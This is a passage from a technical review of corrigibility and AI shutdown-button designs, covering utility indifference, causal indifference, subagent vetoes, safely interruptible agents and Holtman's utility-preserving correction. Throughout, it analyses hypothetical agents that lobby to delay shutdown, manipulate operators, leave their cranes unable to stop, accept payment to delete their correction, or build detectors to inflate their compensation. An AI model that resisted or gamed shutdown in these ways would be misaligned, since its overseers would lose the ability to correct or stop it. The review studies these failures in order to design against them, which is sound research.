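Paying moves the return of 4 from the unpressed cases to the pressed ones. This raises both conditional averages, because 4 is the lowest unpressed return but higher than the only pressed one. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to pay, even though paying leaves it 1 unit poorer whatever the investment returns. If we hold the button's state fixed instead, leaving the programmers alone is worth 4.67 and paying is worth 3.67, whether the button is down or up, so the agent doesn't pay.

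So designers lose nothing by restating weak indifference in terms of interventions. But the revised condition still conflicts with sane pure bets, and this conflict is harder to dismiss because the revised condition does express the idea that the agent shouldn't give anything up to change the probability that the button is pressed.

A commenter on the post suggests letting the agent choose at random. In the example with the programmers, the two best actions each have an expected value of 0.8. Choosing between them with a fair coin keeps that value and leaves the probability of a press at 0.5. But this works only because the two actions tie, and the conditions apply to every pair of actions the agent might face.

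Another reader suggests that the agent should consider only the cases in which it stays switched on. This removes the circular preferences, because the agent now ranks actions by a single number, but the agent will also bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. The reader accepts that this violates the sane pure bets condition, but argues that the condition isn't quite what designers want anyway, because an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't plan to secure good outcomes for itself after a press.

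This is a reasonable point, since programmers who distrust U_N may not mind an agent that disregards how well it will score by U_N after they stop it. But whoever accepted the bet would have a strong reason to press the button, because they would win a real million dollars. The agent would end up paying other people to make a decision that its design was meant to leave to the programmers.

Interventions also don't resolve the example that led one commenter to reject sane pure bets, the AI with the intelligence-boosting virus. The commenter thinks counterfactuals are needed because the virus keeps the button unpressed by changing what people want. But an agent that maximises E[U_N; do(not Press), a1] evaluates both running careful studies and releasing the virus as if the button were unpressed, and the virus still scores higher because it works sooner. The commenter's own proposal adds a separate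 term for U_S, calculated with the button held down.

The post that gives the proof doesn't rule out a solution to the shutdown problem. It recommends looking for designs that break one of the conditions in clear, limited ways, so that the resulting losses stay small. The intervention agent doesn't meet this standard, because there is no limit to how much it will bet on staying switched on.

### The claim that the narrow problem is solved

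The dispute came up again in the comments on Raemon's (2025) post *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, which reprints MIRI's account of why proposals for a switchable agent keep failing. One commenter replied that a known tweak to utility indifference fully solves the narrow problem of switching an AI between two utility functions at any moment without giving it an incentive to control the switch. The tweak calculates the compensation from the agent's actual situation when someone presses the button.

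In the commenter's example, Bob and Alice are walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If anyone presses it, a device records Bob's location, estimates how long each walk would take from there, and adjusts his pay so that his expected total stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10.

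Suppose Bob decides to press the button whenever he runs into heavy traffic. The device takes the traffic into account, so it compensates him for the slow journey he was facing, not the fast one he had hoped for. He therefore gains nothing by linking setbacks to presses. This is the same repair as in the last row of the table about the free arm, and it addresses MIRI's story of an AI that terrifies its user after every setback. Another commenter mentioned a proposal by John Wentworth that appears to avoid the same fault because it also uses interventions instead of conditional probabilities.

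The commenter's claim therefore seems right about managing the news, but Bob has "no incentive to manipulate the button" only if the device's estimates are accurate and he has no side bets on the button. If he could get the device to estimate that the bridge was 5 minutes away instead of 20, a press would earn him an extra £15. The commenter suggests settling the payment afterwards, when everything that happened is known, which would make this kind of cheating harder. Side bets matter because the device adjusts only his pay for the walk.

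The commenter acknowledges that Bob would not prepare for the button being pressed. He would refuse a route that passed close to both landmarks if it added one second to his walk to the bridge, however likely Alice was to press the button. A taxi driver could exploit this by offering to get him to the bridge a minute sooner, provided that the driver could take him to the edge of the city first if anyone pressed the button. Bob would accept, because the device would compensate him for the long trip back. The people who wanted him at the cathedral would pay for the detour and still have to wait for him.

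## Can an agent match its base agent and still keep its shutdown working?

Like Bob on his walk, an indifferent agent won't prepare for its shutdown button to be pressed. It won't give up any U_N to make sure that it can stop when told to, or that the machines it builds will stop too. If keeping the shutdown working lowers U_N even slightly, the agent can't both do that and match its base agent exactly. Several proposals allow a looser match, and each requires someone to decide how much U_N to give up for a working shutdown.

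### The cranes that don't stop

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and is about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but programming it to do so takes time and computing power that the agent could use for construction.

Suppose the agent can choose between three programs (the numbers in this example are not from the paper). The quick program ignores the button. The basic one stops the machinery but leaves some loads hanging, and the thorough one lowers every load before stopping the machinery. The correction f, taken from the 2015 construction, is the U_N the agent expects if nobody presses the button minus the U_S it expects if someone does.

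| Program | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | −1,000 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 10 |
| Basic | 9.9 | −5 | 9.9 + 5 = 14.9 | 9.9 |
| Thorough | 7 | 0 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 7 |

The agent writes the quick program. It won't give up 0.1 units of U_N to avoid losing 995 units of U_S, because the correction fully offsets that loss.

Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper makes this general. As before, let v(a1) be the expected U_N of a first action given no press, and let v_S(a1) be its expected U_S given a press. Take two first actions, a and b, where

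v(a) − v(b) = ε > 0 and v_S(b) − v_S(a) = δ > 0.

Action a is better than b for normal work by ε, and b is better than a for shutting down by δ. The theorem is that the modified agent prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is.

By Theorem 4, the expected U of any first action is v(a1), so the agent values a above b by exactly ε. The shutdown loss δ doesn't affect this comparison. Even when someone presses the button, the agent gets ε more utility by choosing a, because its U_S is lower by δ but the correction is higher by δ + ε.

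The agent does not aim to break its shutdown. If two programs were equally good for normal work, it would be indifferent between them, and a designer could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the safer one. But exact ties are rare, so a very small difference in how well the programs do normal work can decide whether people keep control.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a simpler form of indifference, where an agent that shuts down gets the reward it would have expected from continuing once it had reached the button. The agent has a 10% chance of having a faulty reward function. If going round the button slightly lowers its reward, the agent doesn't do it, and a human who gives the right orders gains 0.9 units on average. If going round slightly raises its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, a faulty agent will do it,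 and no set of orders gives the human a positive result on average. Carey notes that going round the button could equally represent the agent removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

Indifference also removes one good motive for making subagents corrigible. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that makes an extra effort to ensure that a new subagent is corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. An agent that wanted to avoid a press of the shutdown button might do this just to reassure them. An indifferent agent won't, because it has no reason to sacrifice anything to change the chance of a press.

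Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure in Theorem 6, but they don't explain how. This looks mistaken, because his formula also subtracts the agent's expected U_S, and he admitted that his version has much the same failure.

### Why a better base agent doesn't help

A pure maximiser of U_N would write the quick program too. Soares and colleagues conclude that acting precisely like such a maximiser before the shutdown button is pressed is "in direct opposition" to the fourth desideratum, which concerns obedient successors. The flaw therefore arises even when the correction term works as intended, because the term makes the agent match a base agent that doesn't care whether the cranes stop.

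Giving the base agent different beliefs about the button doesn't resolve the conflict. Under the conditioning and intervention rules, the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, so it sees no value in machinery that responds to a press. The carry-on and foresight rules are worse, because an agent following either one expects that the button may be pressed, and machinery that halts would then stop producing U_N. The foresight agent may even see an advantage in the quick program, since the cranes would keep building after the agent itself had shut down.

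The maximisation reading gives a designer slightly more freedom. Under it, the agent compares only policies that shut down after a press, so a designer who counts the cranes as part of what must shut down rules out the quick program, and the agent can maximise over the remaining policies. The imitation reading has no such set to narrow, so the copy must write the quick program if the base agent does.

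Narrowing the set still leaves open how reliable a shutdown has to be. Soares and colleagues ask how much "time and effort" an agent should spend to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They reject preserving it "at all costs", because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

### Adding the two scores

The most direct repair is to make U_S count from the start. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a method called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises:

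E[U_N; do(not Press), π] + E[U_S; do(Press), π]

The agent evaluates each policy twice, once with the button held up and once with it held down, and adds the results. The real chance of a press isn't in the sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. But it now has a reason to prepare for a press. The quick program scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, the basic one 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 and the thorough one 7 + 0 = 7, so the agent writes the thorough program.

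This answer depends on how the designer scales U_S. If the designer multiplies U_S by 0.1, the three sums become −90, 9.4 and 7, and the agent writes the basic program. With a factor of 0.00001 instead, the quick program wins again with 9.99. The scale is the price of a working shutdown, and the designer sets it. The agent departs from its base agent whenever the gain in scaled U_S is larger than the loss of U_N. (It also still takes bad bets on the button, unless U_S counts the losses.)

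Carey and Everitt give conditions under which the method works. In their model, a shutdown counts only if every subagent stops too. They set U_S to 0 if that happens and −k if it doesn't. Their Proposition 17 has two conditions:

1. Once k is large enough, every policy with the highest sum keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping. A cautious policy is one where shutting down does no harm on average.
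2. At least one policy obeys every request to shut down.

If both conditions hold, there is some k for which the agent is "shutdown instructable", meaning it obeys shutdown requests, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious.

The first condition already ensures vigilance and caution, so the proof only has to show that the agent obeys. Suppose every policy's expected U_N lies between −η and η with the button held up. If a disobedient policy fails to shut down with probability p after a press, it scores at most η − kp. An obedient policy incurs no penalty, so it scores at least −η. The obedient policy is therefore guaranteed to score higher when kp is greater than 2η. With η = 10 and p = 0.01, for example, k has to exceed 2,000. The model has finitely many policies, so a single k can be large enough for the obedient policy to outscore every disobedient one.

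For the 2015 version of indifference, Carey and Everitt need the stronger assumption that whatever first action the agent prefers will leave it able to obey later. Writing the quick program breaks that assumption, because no second action will then stop the cranes. Causal indifference needs only one option that keeps obedience possible, and the agent then has a reason to choose that option.

Condition 1 is the weak point because it assumes much of what a designer would want to prove. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that gets more reward by manipulating its operator, who then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they would have wanted. A causally indifferent agent doesn't manipulate *in order to* avoid the request. But because it holds the button fixed when choosing its actions, it also ignores the damage to the operator's judgement, so it manipulates for the reward. The operator gets an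 average utility of −1/4, which is no better than an immediate shutdown.

### A limit instead of an exchange rate

The sum works only if k is neither too small nor extremely large. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the designer wants to rule out a policy that fails to shut down one time in a million. By the inequality above, k must exceed 20 million. A one-in-a-million risk of failure then subtracts more than 20 units, so the agent would rather do no work than accept that risk, which is close to preserving shutdown at all costs.

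A k that is too small is the more likely danger, because the designer has to choose it without knowing what is wrong with U_N. Suppose a mistake in U_N gives the quick program a score of a million instead of 10. The sum is then 999,000, and the agent writes the quick program. The designer could raise k, but if U_N has no upper limit, a large enough mistake will outweigh any k the designer picks. This is consistent with Proposition 17, which guarantees a suitable k for each particular problem, but a designer who distrusts U_N needs one k that works for every possible mistake.

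Researchers have proposed two remedies, both of which set aside the question of whether the agent can influence the button. One is to require a minimum shutdown score, θ. The agent first discards every action that falls below it, then maximises U_N among the rest:

maximise E[U_N; do(not Press), a1] over the actions with E[U_S; do(Press), a1] ≥ θ.

If θ is −10, the agent discards the quick program and writes the basic one, even if U_N mistakenly assigns the quick one a value of a million. If θ is −1, the agent has to write the thorough one.

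An agent with this rule copies its base agent whenever the base agent's choice passes the test. When that choice fails, the agent will give up any amount of U_N to reach θ, but none to exceed it. For example, the agent that writes the basic program won't spend more time on the hanging loads than θ requires. The designer controls this trade-off through θ, which may be hard to choose well. If θ is close to the best available shutdown score, the agent may have little left to do except shut down. If θ is too low, the agent may pass the test with a shutdown that endangers people.

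The other remedy keeps the sum but puts limits on U_N, for example by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent would shut down after a press if it took action a, and let q* be the highest such probability on offer. With a penalty of k for failing to shut down, each action scores:

U_N(a) − k × (1 − q(a))

The safest action scores at least −k × (1 − q*), and U_N can add at most 1 to any other action's score, whatever mistakes it contains. The highest-scoring action must therefore have a shutdown probability of at least q* − 1/k. If the best available probability, q*, is 0.999 and the designer will accept 0.99, k must be at least 1/0.009, or about 111.

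The designer again uses k to set the trade-off, but limiting U_N also changes the base agent. If U_N originally counted buildings without limit, the limited version must assign much less value to the thousandth building than to the first, or very little value to each one. An agent that maximises the limited version may choose differently from the original even before anyone adds U_S.

### Two subagents with a veto

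A design from 2024 replaces the sum with a negotiation between two subagents inside the agent. One maximises U_N as if something outside held the button up, and the other maximises U_S as if something outside held it down. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. Otherwise it takes a default action the designer chose.

The subagents can immediately make one deal, in which the one that turns out to be right about the button's state controls everything after that state becomes known. Each is sure of a different state, so each expects to be in control and thinks it gives up nothing by agreeing. The second action, a2, then follows U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise, as the desiderata require.

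The first action has to satisfy both subagents while neither has been proved wrong, so it must do at least as well as the default on both scores:

E[U_N; do(not Press), a1] ≥ E[U_N; do(not Press), default]

E[U_S; do(Press), a1] ≥ E[U_S; do(Press), default]

Suppose the default is to hire human crane drivers, which scores 4 by U_N and −10 by U_S. The shutdown subagent vetoes the quick program, because its U_S score of −1,000 is worse than the default's −10. The basic and thorough programs beat the default on both scores, so the choice between them depends on how the subagents bargain. If the default is instead to do nothing, which scores 0 on both, the shutdown subagent vetoes the basic program as well.

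A designer therefore controls how far the agent departs from its base agent through two choices, the default action and the bargaining rules. The proposal's designers would give most of the bargaining power to the U_N subagent, so that people could see how the system behaves when it mostly pursues U_N but can still be shut down. The agent then stays close to its base agent, except where the shutdown subagent would do better under the default. They admit that the default is hard to choose. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but if U_S ranks it above everything else, the shutdown subagent will veto all useful work.

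They also list problems that the design doesn't address. The subagents need to agree with each other, and with the people in charge, about what counts as pressing the button. One subagent might break out of the negotiation and act alone. Neither subagent has a reason to maintain the button, because each is already certain of the button's state. Neither would veto a plan just because it would kill the operators as a side effect.

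They are least sure of their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, since bets with outsiders might give it a motive to do so. A reader pointed out that the agent would bet that the button's state is unrelated to whether anyone presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew the two were connected.

The two-subagent version also protects only one opportunity to press the button. Both subagents could accept a successor that obeys the button this time and pursues U_N from then on. The proposed extension adds a subagent for each moment at which someone might first press the button. A critic objected that the same approach would need a huge number of vetoes if people wanted to give the agent many kinds of instruction. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of blocking a plan, at least one would almost certainly block it.

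### Safety goals first

Every repair so far lets U_N decide a good share of the agent's choices. Nayebi gives the ordinary task a much smaller role. His agent has five separate utility functions, in this order of importance:

1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: make only true statements.
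4. Low impact: avoid side effects and irreversible changes.
5. Task utility: do the job.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, in which each weight is larger than the next. If task utility lies between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero, three further gaps must hold:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B / c) × α₅

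For example, let B be 10 and c be 0.1. The weights 340, 300, 220, 210 and 1 satisfy all the inequalities. The smallest side effect then subtracts 0.1 × 210 = 21 from the total, while going from the worst task result to the best adds only 20, so the agent will never accept a side effect to improve its work. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, the fourth weight would have to be above 20,000.

These weights avoid the swamping problem because task utility has an upper limit and the designer chooses the gaps with that limit in mind. They also change the meaning of the last desideratum. In Nayebi's theorem for a single round, the agent maximises task utility subject to the four safety goals, so "otherwise" now means "among the actions that are equally good for safety" rather than "until someone presses the button".

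This agent departs further from its base agent than any of the others. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, so the agent always waits, even when its base agent would start work and nobody is thinking of shutting it down. Carey considered a narrower rule, under which an indifferent agent would let the human break ties. He objected that the agent would then defer whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown, which undermines the reason for giving it any autonomy.

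An agent that puts switch access so far above its task might keep checking its switch forever. Nayebi prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing and penalising any difference in the chance that the switch works, so extra protection earns no reward. But the same formula penalises the agent for repairing a broken switch, because a repair also changes that chance. The agent could still meet the weaker demand in the 2015 definition by reporting the damage, if someone else did the repair.

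Nayebi requires every successor the first agent creates to be corrigible too, and meets this requirement by having each one inherit the same five functions. The designer builds this in, so the agent doesn't have to work out which successors are safe. Nayebi also proves that the agent couldn't work this out in general, because no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility.

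The designer decides in advance to give up the whole task, if necessary, for the smallest gain in safety. In practice, the task's influence depends on how often actions tie on the safety goals. When small penalties make the weights hard to satisfy, Nayebi suggests rounding the penalties up to fixed steps or ignoring those below some tolerance. The tolerance creates more ties, which gives the task more influence, so in choosing it the designer must again decide how much safety to trade for useful work.

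### Some weight for every goal

Nayebi's model has a distinct action for creating a new agent, so a designer can attach rules to it. Outside such a model, it may be impossible to separate building a successor from other ways an agent can limit its future choices. For example, an AI might want paperclips, although its operators may later change its goal to staples. It can commit to paperclips by buying shares in a paperclip company that it can never sell, or by handing its money to a subagent that will always want paperclips, with the same result. It can also stay flexible in two equivalent ways, by keeping the freedom to switch to a staple company or by handing its money to a subagent that the operators can redirect. A requirement to build only corrigible successors is therefore a requirement to keep certain options open.

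This example is the basis for an argument that such an agent must give some weight to every goal it might later receive. Suppose the AI has four options, and the operators are almost certain to change its goal to staples. An entry such as "100 or 0" means the result depends on which goal the AI ends up with.

| Option | Paperclip utility | Staple utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: commit to paperclips | 100 | 0 |
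| B: stay flexible | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C: a few more paperclips, but most of the world destroyed | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D: the same destruction, but some flexibility | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

An AI that cares only about paperclips chooses C or D to gain one extra unit. A general preference for flexibility doesn't help, because D leaves open the widest range of staple results and is still a disaster. To choose B, the AI has to care about staples before anyone changes its goal.

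The weight can be tiny in this example. If the AI scores each option by adding the paperclip utility it would get without the change and w times the staple utility it would get after the change, B scores 100 + 100w and C scores 101 − 1,000,000w. B scores higher when w is above about one in a million, and nearly the same weight is enough to reject D. But with any positive weight, the AI no longer exactly matches the base agent, which would take the extra paperclip.

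The argument assumes that giving an AI more options should never make the expected result worse, judged by the goal it will probably end up with. A designer could reject that assumption and try to keep options like C out of reach, but would have to foresee them. The number of possible goals is another difficulty. Shutdown adds only one goal, and preparing for it takes limited resources. But preparing to run a staple industry could use all the AI's resources, and the operators might choose any of a great many other goals instead.

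The assumption also requires more than a tiny weight. With w at one in a million, the AI would still give up 1,000 units of staple utility for one unit of paperclip utility, even though the operators will almost certainly want staples. To make the best choice from every set of options, it would have to weight each goal by the probability that the operators will want it. If the chance of a change were 99%, staples would count 99 times as much as paperclips.

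But if the AI updated those weights whenever its own actions changed the odds, it would have the same incentive as an AI with a simple switch between two utility functions: to push its operators towards whichever goal it expected to score higher. The designer can avoid this by fixing the weights before the AI acts. If the estimate is wrong, the AI would prepare too much or too little for a change of goal, but it would gain nothing by making the change more or less likely.

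## How is the match defined for agents that learn or act many times?

The three-step model gives an agent one choice before a single possible press. A working robot makes thousands of choices, and people may stop it many times while it is still learning its job. For such a robot, matching a base agent could mean taking the same action at every step, doing equally well in the long run, or earning the same reward until people step in. Three constructions each use a different one of these standards and a different base agent.

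### Interruptions as forced actions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one job, fetching earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to fetch boxes, but their interruptions changed the task it is learning. Deleting the interrupted trips from its training data would probably bias the robot too.

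This differs from the shutdown problem in two ways. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers wrote the right reward function, whereas the 2015 paper assumes that U_N may be wrong. The robot also keeps its goal throughout. Armstrong's *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (2016) defines corrigibility as safe value change and interruptibility as safe policy change.

Orseau and Armstrong stop the interruptions from looking like part of the task by treating them as actions of the robot itself. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

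- I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that says whether the history h calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has sent a stop signal or the robot is near a cliff.
- θ is a cap on how often an interruption takes effect.
- π_INT is the policy the agent follows during an interruption, such as walking indoors or standing still.

If π is the agent's own policy, the policy it really follows is:

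INT(π)(a | h) = θ × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ × I(h)) × π(a | h)

The cap is there because an agent that people always stop at the same spot can never find out what lies beyond it. The designers therefore start θ below 1, so that the agent ignores some stop signals, and raise θ towards 1 as the agent learns.

To test an agent, take the history h_t that it has reached after t steps, interruptions included. Let V*(h_t) be the reward that an optimal agent could expect from there if nobody interrupted it again, and let V_π(h_t) be what the learner's own policy would earn on the same supposition. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, the designers can choose a rising θ such that, with probability 1:

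V*(h_t) − V_π(h_t) → 0

A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. In both versions, the base agent already knows the best policy for the uninterrupted task, and the learner has to match its value in the long run. The two agents may choose differently between equally good actions, and the definition puts no limit on what the learner does early on. Both agents start from the same history, so a mistake the learner can't undo doesn't count against it for ever.

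An agent that maximises reward and accurately predicts interruptions can fail this test. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. One action earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in its current state. Another earns 1 and takes the agent to a second state, where it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0.

Without interruptions, always going for the 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions happen at least half the time in the second state, always going for the 1 is worth less than 1.75. Staying put is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8, so the agent stays put, and the gap of 0.2 between it and the base agent never closes. This example applies the earlier foresight rule over many steps.

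### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa needs a change

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), for the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards a target. If the action earned r and led to the state s′, the target is:

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that the agent really takes next:

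r + γ × Q(s′, the next action taken)

Suppose the agent in the example has just moved to the second state, and its table already has the right values for the uninterrupted task. The good action there is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the forced one is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

| Target for moving to the second state | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
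| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

If interruptions come half the time, Sarsa's targets average 1.75. Its estimate for staying put is higher, at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it starts to avoid the place where people interrupt it. The interruptions don't affect Q-learning's target, because it always assumes the best next action.

The proof for Q-learning has four steps:

1. Despite the interruptions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
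2. By a standard theorem, its estimates then converge on the true values for the uninterrupted task.
3. The agent explores less and less, so its own policy settles on the action with the highest estimate, which is the optimal one.
4. Meanwhile θ rises to 1, so in the end a stop signal almost always works.

Endless exploration and reliable interruptions are hard to combine. In one solution from the paper, the agent explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and ignores an interruption with the same probability. Both probabilities are 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. The chance of doing both on the same visit is 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which is enough to guarantee that the agent tries everything infinitely often.

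A stop signal that fails one time in ten may be tolerable in a simulator, but not in a machine that works near people. The convergence theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown violates that assumption, so the theorem applies better to pauses and detours.

Sarsa can pass the test with a correction that Armstrong and O'Rourke write out. After an interruption, it adds to its target γ times the value of the action its own policy would have taken minus the value of the forced action. In the example, this adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and raises the target from 1.5 to 2. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the paper's method as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received the reward it expected. That fits the corrected Sarsa better than Q-learning, for which the correction is always zero.

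Orseau and Armstrong also consider an ideal agent that no computer could run and that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They prove that designers can make even this agent safely interruptible, so that it won't try to stop an operator from repeatedly forcing it to act suboptimally. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility. The result is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent *must* resist shutdown, but we can infer little from it about agents that nobody has designed this way.

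Hudson objects that the method works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. This seems true of the theorems, which make I and θ part of the agent rather than the environment and so don't cover an agent that can edit its own interruption code.

### A correction calculated at the press

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* leaves out learning. Its agent predicts its world perfectly and must match its base agent in every action before the button is pressed.

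The agent's reward function is part of the world, so the agent can protect it, change it or lose it. It is a "realistic" agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, so it foresees such changes but judges them by its present function. Its reward at each step depends on the button:

- Before a press, the reward is R_N.
- At the step when the press comes, it is R_S + f.
- At every later step, it is R_S.

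R_N and R_S score single steps, and their discounted sums play the part of U_N and U_S. If x is the state of the world at the moment of the press, the correction is:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is the total R_N that a maximiser of R_N would collect from x onwards, and V_S(x) is the total R_S that a maximiser of R_S would collect from x onwards. The agent does the calculation itself at the time of the press, so the designers don't have to guess the right figure in advance.

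The car factory described earlier runs for 25 steps, and the press comes after step 6. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Over the remaining 19 steps, petrol cars would have yielded 20 units a step by R_N, or about 173 after discounting, while electric cars yield 10 a step, or about 86.5. The correction is the difference, about 86.5, so the press is worth about 86.5 + 86.5 = 173, the same as carrying on.

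The main theorem follows from this balance:

1. After a press, the correction is a fixed sum, as in the 2015 construction, so the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of R_S.
2. At the press, the agent's expected total is V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N.
3. Before a press, the agent's forecast is a tree of possible futures. Cut every branch at the point where a press occurs and write V_N there. The result is the tree that a maximiser of R_N would draw up, so both agents pick the same action.

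The match also covers ties, because both agents break them by the same fixed rule. This is the imitation reading in its strictest form. The base agent maximises R_N and its button has no effect on its goal, so it chooses by the carry-on rule. Holtman sometimes describes the agent as assuming that nobody will ever press the button, but warns that this is inaccurate in some cases, because the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the press.

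A correction that depends on the actual situation when the button is pressed also removes the reward for managing the news. Holtman let the agent gamble for 20 cars or none, using an arm that took no resources to build and pressed the button if the agent lost. With a version of the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. With Holtman's own correction, it gambled only when the chance was at least 50%, where the expected output at least matches the usual ten cars. The agent still causes a press whenever it gambles and loses, which Holtman counts as a failure of the third desideratum. He expects the agent not to build the arm if doing so takes resources and the agent can gamble without one.

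The 2015 formula is also undefined when the agent is certain of a button press, as it often is in this simulation. Holtman's simulator used a value of 0 in those cases, and the agent lobbied people to delay the press.

### What the factory agent does

Holtman varied the agent's lobbying power, which is how many steps one step of lobbying can move the press. The uncorrected agent lobbied whenever it could, but the pattern of its lobbying depended on this power.

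| Lobbying power | What the uncorrected agent does |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lobbies once and delays the press by one step |
| 0.5 | Lobbies from the start until the step before the press |
| 1 | Works for five steps, then lobbies until almost the end of the factory's life |
| 2 | Works for five steps, then lobbies every second step, and the press never comes |
| 5 | Works for five steps, then lobbies every fifth step, and the press never comes |

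At all five settings, the agent with the correction built petrol cars for six steps without lobbying, then switched to electric cars when people pressed the button.

A fixed reward can also stop the lobbying, but only at one exact value. With a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent did not influence the press when an electric car was worth 2 after it. The agent delayed the press when the car was worth 1.5 and brought it forward when the car was worth 2.5. If people waited until the press to choose the value, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about that choice instead.

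The corrected agent plans as badly for a press as its base agent does. In one run, it could stop production for a step to build equipment that doubles its output of petrol cars. It did so even at step 6, just before a press it knew was coming, and never used the equipment.

In another run, the electric line would fail at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3. The uncorrected agent gave up the car, but the corrected one didn't, so the line failed and the factory then stood idle.

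Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 at every step where a maximiser of R_S could no longer reach a total of at least 5. With the penalty, the agent saves the electric line. This resembles the minimum shutdown score discussed earlier, but Holtman adds it to R_N, so it also enters the calculation of the correction. The theorem still holds and the match is still exact, because the corrected agent now has to match a new base agent that values keeping shutdown possible. Measured by the original R_N, this new base agent gives up a car and gains nothing in return.

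### What the proof covers

Unlike the 2015 agent, Holtman's has a reason to protect its shutdown goal. The 2015 correction makes up for any loss of U_S, whatever the cause. Holtman's correction subtracts V_S, which is what an *intact* maximiser of R_S would collect. Suppose V_N is 10 and V_S is 3, but the agent's shutdown goal has become corrupted, so that after a press it would earn only 1 by the original R_S. A press is then worth 1 + 10 − 3 = 8, instead of the 10 it would be worth with the goal intact. As long as there is some chance of a press, the agent does better by keeping the goal intact. Broken equipment would hold back an intact maximiser just as much, so the correction makes up for that loss, which is why Holtman needs the penalty.

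He attributes part of the 2015 paper's negative result to its model, which puts the utility function outside the world. Nothing can damage the function there, so the agent has no reason to use any resources to protect it.

The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The agent and the two maximisers in the correction always choose actions that preserve their reward functions.
2. No reward depends on which function the agent has.
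3. The world responds to an action in the same way whichever function the agent has.

Holtman tests the first with a visitor who offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. Without the correction, it would then lobby for about five steps, losing one car per step, so six cars more than cover the loss. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,006. But an agent with a very large penalty would devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes, and a blackmailer could extract cars from it with a threat that isn't very credible.

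If the third assumption fails, the agent can cheat by building a detector that reads the agent's reward function and slows down electric car production if that function is R_S. The real agent's function is the combined R, so production slows down only for the imaginary maximiser of R_S inside the correction. That lowers V_S and raises the compensation, so the agent builds the detector and lobbies for an early press. Holtman's improved correction gives the imaginary agents the same stored function as the real one, so the detector can't distinguish them. The proof for this version needs only the assumption about preserving reward functions.

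Holtman claims that his agent satisfies all five of the 2015 desiderata, plus a sixth about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. His equivalence proofs cover shutting down after a press and otherwise acting like the base agent. For the bans on preventing and causing a press, he relies on designers to make interference disadvantageous to the agent and to write an R_N that does not itself give the agent a reason to touch the button.

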